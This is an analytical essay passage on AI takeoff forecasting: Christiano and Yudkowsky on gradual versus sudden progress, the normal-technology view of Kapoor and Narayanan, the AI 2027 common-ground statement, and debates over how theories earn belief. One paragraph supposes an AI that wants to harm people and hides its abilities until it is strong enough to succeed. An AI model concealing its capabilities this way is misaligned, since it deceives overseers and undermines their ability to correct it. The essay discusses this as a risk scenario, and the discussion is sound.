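This is roughly the pattern Christiano's model predicts, although the third row has only six trends. Several of the largest jumps were also of little practical use. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, which ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

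Christiano finds nuclear weapons the most awkward case for his view, and he called them the outer limit of what looks plausible. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in destruction per dollar, though the evidence is weak. Christiano noted that the project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

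AlexNet produced no jump of even ten years in the rate of labelling errors, which supports Christiano's view, but the comparison used only two years of earlier contest results. The aeroplane's record offers some support for both men's views. According to Grace, the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the ocean liners if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But its range was too short, and aeroplanes kept getting faster before they could make the crossing. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump of more than a century.

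Steady progress in speed and range produced a sudden drop in the time it took to cross the ocean. Intercontinental missiles caused another drop in 1957, because a ballistic missile has to go extremely fast to travel that far. Yudkowsky could reasonably say that AI might improve just as steadily until it no longer needs human help, and then have its whole effect at once. But Grace adds that someone watching the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could plausibly have predicted the 1957 drop. The gradualist could say the same about AI, provided somebody is measuring the right things.

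### AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano's account of takeoff begins when AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive. Suppose that systems double in ability every 12 months while humans do the research. If AI then takes over, and each doubling of ability also doubles the speed of research, the next doubling takes 6 months and the one after that takes 3. Starting from the 12-month doubling, the total time for *n* doublings is

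12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months

Two doublings take 18 months and five take a little over 23. The formula then fits infinitely many more into the last three weeks or so. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but Christiano's "slow" takeoff still bears little resemblance to ordinary economic change.

Christiano expected the transition to be gradual because of the speed at which it would start. He argued that if AI was improving steadily, it should overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, with doublings that took around a year. He saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double in ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of research well enough to say when this happened, and asked when exactly human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He also asked whether a few slow humans, such as journal editors, could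 prevent the doubling from ever happening. Christiano said he meant the field's total output, with all its real bottlenecks included.

He conceded that a very abrupt takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI for research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. The gradualist model therefore depends on people starting to use each system at about the time it becomes useful.

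### The growth prediction

*Takeoff Speeds* applies this view to the world economy, predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, it predicts an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

For output to double in four years, it must grow by about 19% a year. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, a rate at which output doubles in about 23 years. Growth would have to be six times as fast to meet the first half of the prediction.

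Gradual progress could still be fast. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do any work that humans do, and AI output triples every year while human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
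| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in the fifth year. Christiano's prediction would come true, but the economy would have gone from slow growth to doubling in a year within five years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts sets beside Christiano's, would call this takeoff moderate and reserves "slow takeoff" for one that lasts decades or centuries.

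The table also shows a weakness in the test, which is that the prediction can fail even if AI improves smoothly. If AI output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI produced half as much as humans. Total output would have grown by only about 50% over the previous four years, or by 70% if human output was rising at 3% a year, so the prediction would fail. The prediction therefore depends on how fast AI output grows as well as how smoothly. The cutoff is a little over a tripling of AI output each year.

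Christiano himself described a possible future that would contradict the gradual view, in which AI replaces human researchers and takes off entirely in software before earlier systems have done much for the physical economy. He thought this unlikely, but called it the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to him.

### Whether regulation would keep AI out of the economy

Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until AI no longer needs the human economy. One reason is that output is the sum of a vast number of things, many of them interdependent, so a big improvement in one barely moves the total. The other is regulation. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is worth little on ordinary roads. It could be worth a lot in new cities where every car drove itself, but governments don't let people build such cities. He said the present economy "rejects improvement based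 on small amounts of cleverness" and rewards only enough cleverness to get around the rules, as Bitcoin did.

Astral Codex Ten describes another way growth could look normal until the end. An AI that wanted to harm people, but needed another year of improvement to succeed, would have a reason to hide its abilities until then. Its progress could be smooth while its visible effect on the economy stayed small.

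Christiano answered that explosive growth would start in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment, power lines, semiconductors and everything else that goes into a data centre, rather than in housing and medicine, Yudkowsky's usual examples. Some governments might refuse to allow more of these, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Cotra added that companies could use AI in chip design, manufacturing and shipping without selling anything new to the public, and that Google already used machine learning to distribute work among its AI chips.

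A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the industries behind computing make up 2.5% of world output and double every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. World output would then more than double between the second year and the sixth, without doubling in any single year. The first half of Christiano's prediction would therefore come true even if regulators blocked AI from every hospital and building site. This assumes they don't also block the mines, power stations and factories that computing needs, which require permits in many countries too.

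Yudkowsky partly conceded this point. He said that if AI greatly improved the whole process of making chips, with no other bottleneck, that would be a more important part of an explosion than he usually imagined. World output might rise by only about 10%, because chips had been a small part of it. The computing industry may therefore be a better place to test his model than the world economy.

### What the gradualist view forbids

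Christiano's view that progress is gradual most clearly rules out a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it. Such a doubling would be clear evidence against his view, but the evidence might come too late to help anyone.

Other events would count against Christiano's view earlier, such as AI leaping from useless to worth $100 billion a year in a field where many well-funded groups were already competing, or going from far below human ability to far above it within weeks on work that companies badly want done. Christiano said he would be surprised if returns much larger than the investment were common, but not if a project returned ten times its research costs and someone had picked it out because it worked well. He also agreed, with some reservations about wording, that the first system able to end the world must be a plain example of technology that is already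 earning trillions of dollars. He would be wrong about this if the system came from an obscure project that nobody else had thought worth funding.

Christiano's model also requires AI to double the total output of AI research before the explosion. When Yudkowsky suggested that human gatekeepers might prevent this by holding up the process, Christiano replied that in that case he would have been wrong.

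## The view that limits of scaling and slow adoption hold AI back

Christiano's model assumes that AI systems will keep improving as they get larger, and that people will put each system to work at about the time it becomes useful. The two versions of the slow-change view each reject one of these assumptions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, dispute the first, arguing that larger language models will not reach general intelligence without new ideas. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan dispute the second in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy.

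The argument that scaling has limits and the argument that adoption is slow are independent, though people often group all four as AI sceptics. Even if someone found the ideas that LeCun thinks are missing, hospitals and courts might not adopt the resulting AI any faster. Kapoor and Narayanan assume that AI may keep improving quickly, so a halt in the progress of language models would not strengthen their argument.

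### Ideas that larger language models may lack

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Marcus thinks this produces an excellent mimic that can't reliably grasp a rule and apply it to cases unlike those in its training. He argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that a mind needs something like the variables of algebra, which can take any value. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* added that scaling trends describe how well a system predicts words, which is different from understanding them. He wants hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic tools such as logic and computer code.

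LeCun argues that text provides too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and has learned from it how objects behave. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns a "world model", uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and picks the actions with the best predicted results.

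He has also argued from arithmetic. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of sending an answer irrecoverably off course. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000.

The word "irrecoverably" is a problem for LeCun's formula because a system that checks its work can go back and fix a mistake. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system, using 2.6 billion tokens at a cost of $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, sharply criticised the report because the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. LeCun's formula in its simple form therefore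 can't be right for such systems, though this doesn't settle the rest of his case.

General intelligence from larger language models alone would refute this position. LeCun put a date on a version of the claim in January 2025, when he said that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. At the end of that year he left Meta to start a company that builds world models. Marcus has made dated bets. Yudkowsky also expected that scaling GPT-3 directly would not be enough, so a stall in language models would support him and the two sceptics against Christiano, but would do little to decide between Yudkowsky and the sceptics.

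The usual objection is that sceptics keep changing what they say AI can't do. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Scott Alexander tells Pinker, a psychologist, that he seems to have thought further gains implausible at each new GPT since 2019. A subtler form of the objection is that Marcus and LeCun can respond to any success by saying the system contained a new idea. Marcus did something similar in his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, where he argued that recent systems had improved because they could run code, the sort of symbolic tool he had long recommended.

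That reply is fair, since he had asked for such tools for more than twenty years. But the position still rules out very little, because no leading laboratory only makes its language models larger. If an ordinary engineering team can supply the missing idea in a year, the need for it does little to limit progress. The claim becomes informative when the person making it says beforehand which additions would count as new and how long they should take. LeCun has come closer to this by naming the design he expects to become dominant.

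### From a capable system to a changed economy

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of what enthusiasts say about the direction and mostly dispute the speed.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces better methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. In the third stage, people decide to use the products and learn how. In the fourth, organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not necessarily speed up the others.

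Proponents of this view cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned whole buildings around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Innovation is also slow when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better software lets them drive in harder conditions, and that driving supplies better data. This process took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Many firms also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI may have to learn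 it separately at each firm.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI makes a fraction *p* of some work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan splits software engineering roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes writing code a hundred times faster but speeds up nothing else, the whole job gets only about 1.5 times faster. He says AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. This is decent evidence against the simple theory that programmers become obsolete once AI can program, but weaker evidence about what would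 happen if AI learned to do the other two thirds.

### Intelligence and power

The essay also argues that intelligence matters less than power, which it defines as the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the climate. Yudkowsky's argument starts instead from what separated early humans from chimps. The two comparisons cover different periods, so neither refutes the other.

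AI is one of those tools, so Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with people who use AI. They think AI will be far ahead only in a few tasks, like chess, where speed is decisive. In many others, they believe that chance limits performance and that skilled people are already near that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

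Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the limit. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that they had meant trained teams with good data and tools, not the unaided brain. The prediction now looks vulnerable, because *the ai superforecasters are here*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, describes traders who say their AI forecasters have made large profits on prediction markets. The post treats their claims as credible, while acknowledging that one such record could be luck. However, beating a market isn't quite the same as beating a trained team, and the 2025 essay didn't specify how much to allow for ordinary human failings such as overconfidence.

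### What the normal-technology view forbids

The essay's opening, in the version the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, says that it describes the "median outcome" and puts no probabilities on its predictions, so nobody can calculate an exact likelihood ratio for it. It still rules out some outcomes, including the sudden automation of a large part of the economy and an economic transformation within a few years. The title of a June 2026 essay by the same pair, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, is also an undated prediction.

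In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) noted that the disappointing release of GPT-5 had won them supporters, and told those supporters they had misunderstood. Their theory is about the slowness of AI's impacts, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. They deserve some credit for turning down evidence in their favour, but their rule means that most AI news cannot test the theory. They add that many readers find the core of the thesis almost a tautology.

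The view has one exception, which has become more prominent. The original essay said its argument held even if progress in AI methods could be sped up without limit. According to a footnote in the guide, the thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026) was writing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the two men once said self-improvement was not a crux for them, and it is now the closest thing they have to one.

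Proponents of this view have begun to test it. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars in computing credits. The original researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions.

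Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer to make AI systems more efficient without starting an explosion. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same progress. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. Their disagreement depends on whether skill at checkable problems carries over to research where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad.

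### A billion users and slow adoption

More than a billion people now use AI, which seems inconsistent with slow adoption. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by Alexander, lists slow diffusion first among the six claims it rejects. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that having access to AI is not the same as using it. One study found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered systems that reason at length before answering, under 1% of users chose them on any given day.

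Hours are a better measure than users, but a low share of hours is weak evidence of slow adoption by itself. If 2% of working hours had involved AI in 2024 and the share doubled every year, it would reach 64% in 2029. The second example may even support the other side, because the guide reports that use of the reasoning systems rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing them automatically. One product change therefore removed much of that barrier. The two sides will probably keep disagreeing until someone specifies what share of working hours, by what year, would count as fast adoption.

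### The joint statement of November 2025

Kapoor and Narayanan's best-known opponents are Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, participants including Larsen and Kapoor tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised when they couldn't. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the two groups together to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

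The central term in the statement is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology until about the time strong AGI arrives. Both think it possible that AI will beat experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI will not be discovering new science independently by then. This last expectation has held up least well, at least if mathematics counts as science.

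| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, because it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence about automated AI research | Little about whether AI can do the job |
| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
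| What follows if AI automates AI research? | Rapid gains in ability | Other bottlenecks may limit progress |
| Will people still outperform AI in many jobs? | Not after strong AGI | Yes, for at least 50 years |

According to the statement, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. The statement gives no comparable outcome that would refute *AI 2027*, although its authors do respond to evidence and had moved their median dates two to four years later since April. One reader asked in the comments what each side could observe in the next two or three years that would most change its mind. The two groups had said only that they were working on measures to distinguish between the futures they predict.

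Amdahl's law helps to explain why it is hard to test these views against each other. If AI does its share of research a hundred times faster, automating half the work makes the whole about twice as fast. Automating 90% makes it about 9 times as fast, 99% about 50 times, and only complete automation makes it 100 times as fast. For a long time, the data will fit both the view that AI will take over the last tenth of the work and the view that it won't.

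In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. If the estimate is right, progress at Anthropic has come close to the doubling in pace that marks the start of takeoff in Christiano's account, although he meant the whole field. The formula gives a doubling when AI has automated half the work, which is consistent with both groups' accounts.

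People who agree that something will "probably not" happen can still assign it very different probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that Kokotajlo gives strong AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2029 and Narayanan gives it 1%. Both can sign the statement that it probably won't. If it does arrive, the odds shift towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 30, but if it doesn't, they shift towards Narayanan's by a factor of only 1.4, or half a bit of evidence. If they gave it 60% and 5% chances of arriving by the end of 2035, a decade without strong AGI would still favour the normal-technology view by only about 2.4 to 1.

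## Whether a theory must predict something new before it is believed

New events are slow to show which rival model is right, so it is tempting to rely on known facts, as Yudkowsky does when he argues from the difference between humans and chimps. On 14 September 2021, he and Ngo debated whether a theory that explains known facts well deserves confidence before it has successfully predicted any new ones.

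They were discussing expected utility theory, which describes how a consistent agent makes choices. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and weights it by the probability that a given action will lead there. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of

P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

and the agent picks the action with the highest total. An even chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, comes to 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome worth 4.

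Yudkowsky suggested learning the theory by finding people whose choices violate it and working out how to take their money. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a dollar for each swap she likes. After three swaps, a trader can leave her with her original fruit and three dollars less. Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to avoid such losses and to steer efficiently towards whatever outcomes it values, and his fear of catastrophe depends on this. Ngo agreed that an AI that did a lot of this steering would be very dangerous, but doubted that the theory was a good enough guide to the AI people will build.

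### What Ngo asked for

Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted, and suggested looking in economics. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained humans to run around the savanna, yet they had also gone to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking instead for predictions people had made using the theory.

Yudkowsky answered that there are few new predictions because common sense usually predicted the same things first. He compared the theory with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy orgasms. No other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, he said, but a sceptic will dismiss it as too obvious to count.

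Ngo accepted that most of a deep theory's predictions would already be known. But biologists have also used evolution to predict things nobody knew, and he expected the same from expected utility if it was as fundamental as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky then predicted that if people train an AI until it solves many novel problems, it will by default weigh outcomes by value and likelihood and divide its resources accordingly. Ngo pointed out that he had asked for predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky predicted that people will want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way round it.

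Ngo thought this was too easy, since any theory can fit facts that are already known. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that a theory fits everything only when somebody derives its predictions incorrectly. Ngo replied that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly. People tend to overestimate how strongly the known data favour a theory that matches them elegantly, and Ngo considered falsifiable predictions roughly the only reliable protection against this. He called their absence "a particularly large warning sign", without claiming that it refuted the theory, and objected that Yudkowsky was denying that such signs exist.

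Yudkowsky's best reply was that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and we have already seen what both produced. He argued that anyone who refuses to reason from them will still form opinions about AI, but will base them on some unstated theory. He said he allowed for the weakness of his evidence by being less confident, like someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks that way, less sure than someone with a map. Ngo argued instead that, with only two examples, it is a serious gap that nobody has used the theory to predict anything about them.

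Later that day, Yudkowsky complained that people make this criticism selectively. He asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, much of which explains why its theories needn't fit even the known history of human evolution. The complaint is fair, although the essay did make a testable prediction about economic growth. It was still too early to test that prediction, so neither side had the kind of success Ngo wanted.

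In another conversation that autumn, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky said nothing much came to mind, and that under his model he would expect to know such things only in "a rare flash of predictability". He credited Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3's abilities.

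### Known facts as evidence

Philosophers distinguish prediction from accommodation, in which a theorist builds a theory to fit known facts. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gave the name "predictivist thesis" to the common belief that a fact supports a theory less if it was already known when the theory was proposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes mainly impressed the ignorant.

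Taken too literally, Bayes' rule gives known facts no weight at all. For a theory *T* and a fact *E*,

P(*T* given *E*) = P(*T*) × P(*E* given *T*) / P(*E*)

If we already know the evidence *E* for a theory *T*, both P(*E*) and P(*E* given *T*) are 1, so *E* doesn't change the probability of *T*. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The result can't be right, because astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it with general relativity, and they were right to be impressed. Colin Howson proposed using the probabilities we would have assigned if we had not known *E*.

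Howson's answer supports Yudkowsky, who was attempting the same calculation when he asked why organisms enjoy things associated with reproduction and not, say, rolling down hills. But Ngo's warning applies to this calculation, because finding the probability requires people to set aside something they know, and they are bad at this. It is hard to say, for example, how likely a moon landing would have seemed to somebody who had only watched early humans chip stones.

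Even an accurate prediction is useful only in comparison with a rival theory's. Evolutionary psychology gains a great deal of support when compared with a theory in which organisms might enjoy anything. Expected utility theory gains almost no support from the fact that people want some things more than others, because Ngo expects that too. The essay *Is strong coherence anti-natural* offers a more serious rival. It contends that humans and animals have learned habits of judgement that grow stronger or weaker with the situation, rather than maximising one fixed utility function. Both accounts predict that people will look for ways round a regulation, but they disagree about whether someone's trade-offs stay the same when the situation changes.

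Psychologists have tested expected utility theory on people. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four, so no set of utilities can produce both answers. The theory therefore makes precise predictions about humans, and some of them are wrong. Yudkowsky only needs it to hold roughly, and to hold better as minds become more capable. The second is a separate claim, and facts about what people want don't establish it.

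### How much it matters that a theory came first

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Maher's thought experiment about two people and a coin. One watches 99 flips that show no obvious pattern, recites the results, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. The other predicts all 100 flips in advance, also giving heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust only the second person's prediction for flip 100. Even if only one person in a billion could foresee coin flips, 99 correct predictions would make foresight more than 600 billion billion times as likely as luck.

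Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 flips simply alternate between heads and tails. The person who watched them then seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted them. A simple pattern that covers all the known cases can justify a forecast without a record of successful predictions. This helps the case of Yudkowsky, who applies expected utility so widely because he considers it a very simple pattern.

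Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain when the order matters. Overfitting means matching the accidents in a set of data as well as the real pattern, which makes forecasts worse. They use a score that adjusts for this:

log P(data given the model's best fit) − *k*

where *k* is the number of quantities the theorist can adjust. A model with two of them and a log probability of −50 scores −52. Another with ten might fit better, at −45, but it scores −55, so we should expect it to forecast worse.

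If we can see both theories and calculate their scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. But if we can't see how someone arrived at a theory, a successful prediction is a sign that they didn't overfit. So Hitchcock and Sober's argument supports Yudkowsky where a theory is explicit, and Ngo where outsiders have to trust its author's judgement. Ngo later described his own position in much the same way, writing that Yudkowsky was entitled to trust his intuitions but that other people needed some evidence that those intuitions were accurate.

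The number of adjustable quantities matters especially when there are only two cases to fit. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, and can pass through any two points. The comparison is a bit harsh, because the two cases here, natural selection and humans, each supply many separate facts. But expected utility theory has many adjustable quantities, because a theorist can choose what the agent wants. If an agent's sense of honour makes it turn down money, as in Ngo's example, we can always explain the refusal by giving honour a high utility. The philosopher John Worrall argues that evidence we use to set a quantity like this supports the general theory only if we have independent reasons to believe it. By contrast, the apparent backward motion of planets followed directly from Copernicus's idea that the Earth also moves round the sun, so it was good evidence for the idea even though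 people had observed it since antiquity.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who revised Popper's account of science, gives Ngo his strongest support. In his view, a research programme has a hard core that its members won't give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these succeed. If the adjustments only accommodate contrary evidence, Lakatos considered the programme pseudoscientific. By this standard, expected utility as a theory of AI had little to show in 2021. But Lakatos also judged programmes against their rivals over the long run, so the demand for successful new predictions applies to Christiano and Ngo too.

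Few philosophers would now say that only new predictions count. *State of the field*, a review of the subject, describes that view as no longer "on the table". Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, even finds an advantage in accommodation (explaining data that were already known), which is that nobody could have faked the data to suit a theory that didn't exist yet. This matters little here, because nobody in this debate suspects fraud.

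In the comments under the published log, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was treating a mathematical idea like probability as if it were an empirical theory like Newton's gravity. We check whether planets move as a particular use of calculus describes, but we don't expect calculus itself to predict a new planet. Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the idea was clear enough to apply. He compared using an unclear idea to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money "flows". New predictions would help him tell a well-defined theory from a suggestive metaphor.

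### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave one in the same comments. A bacterium can often turn a chemical A into B and B back into A, depending on which it has more of. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so he expected the cell to suppress one. Under expected utility theory, the same idea extends to the whole metabolism. At any moment, we should be able to assign every chemical a "value" such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

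Suppose that turning A into B uses one unit of energy, worth 1, and that turning B into A uses none. The cell should run the first reaction only if B is worth at least 1 more than A, and the second only if A is worth at least as much as B. No pair of values satisfies both conditions. A biologist could measure every active reaction in a cell and use a computer to check whether any list of values satisfies all the conditions. If none does, the prediction has failed.

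That tests the utilities but not the probabilities. To test the probabilities, Wentworth turned to stored resources such as fat, whose value should be an average over the environments the organism might face next, weighted by probability. If fat is worth 10 in a famine and 2 in good times, and the organism treats a famine as 25% likely, fat should be worth 4 now. A second kind of store, worth 6 in a famine and 1 in good times, should then be worth 2.25. If its actual value were 4, the organism would be treating a famine as 60% likely when valuing the second store but 25% likely when valuing fat, and the theory would be wrong about that organism.

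Wentworth had not seen any experimental results, so these were advance predictions. He also thought they were trivial to anyone who understood the theory, since they only require that organisms not waste resources. A success would be limited evidence about minds, because natural selection should make bacteria use resources efficiently in the conditions they evolved in, regardless of how minds work. Ngo could accept the result and still doubt that a neural network trained on text will pursue goals consistently in situations it has never encountered.

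Wentworth expected some exceptions, and his second prediction was that when a cell seems to waste energy, it is probably doing something useful that nobody had noticed. Cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected that this seemed to protect the theory even if its prediction failed. He wanted to know which observation could count against it.

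This is a case of the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Here the theory *T*, that cells don't waste resources, needs an auxiliary assumption *A*, that biologists already know what the cell uses its energy for. A failed prediction shows that *T* or *A* is false, but not which one.

When a prediction fails, probabilities can show how much less to believe the theory *T* and the assumption *A*. Suppose we give *T* 80% and *A* 60%, independently, and think the prediction will fail half the time if either is false. A failure then lowers *T* only to 62%, but lowers *A* to 23%. Shimi's complaint would be justified if Wentworth could stop there. But Wentworth replied that his second prediction is also falsifiable, and that finding no hidden function would be a very big strike against the theory.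 Suppose biologists find nothing using a method that detects a hidden function 90% of the time when there is one. *T* then falls from 62% to 20%.

Shimi liked this answer, and Lakatos would have approved of it, since the adjustment leads to a new test. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers similarly proposed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit but never found the planet. The word "useful" is the weak point in Wentworth's version, because an imaginative biologist can think of a use for almost anything. It would help to agree beforehand that a function counts only if, for example, blocking it makes cells grow more slowly in some stated condition. *Embedded Agency* also raises, but does not resolve, the practical difficulty of recovering a bacterium's utility function from a complete description of its physics.

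Auxiliary assumptions cause the same trouble in debates about AI. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model ruled out narrow AI systems writing scientific papers that pass review. It didn't, because Yudkowsky thought reviewers already accepted a lot of empty work. He gave that excuse in advance, which makes it more respectable than one invented afterwards. But as Ngo noted, it left them with one fewer test on which their predictions differed.

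### A right argument about the wrong subject

Ngo began the September conversation with Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that AI could become very powerful by improving itself. Deep learning had since produced impressive systems without self-improvement, and Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky now trusted expected utility too much, as he had the earlier argument.

Yudkowsky said his mistake was to make a right argument about the wrong subject. He attributed it to something close to what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, according to which projects usually fail at some boring point before they reach the interesting problem people like to worry about. For example, a company may prepare to serve a million users and then fail because it can't hire enough programmers, even though its ideas about serving those users may have been good. Similarly, he had looked for the most powerful reply to Hanson and overlooked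 the duller possibility that researchers would make rapid progress by using many more chips.

At first Ngo found the distinction mostly semantic. His better objection was that forecasting anything with an argument of this kind requires assuming that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant. If that assumption is false, the argument for the forecast was wrong after all. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such assumptions out loud.

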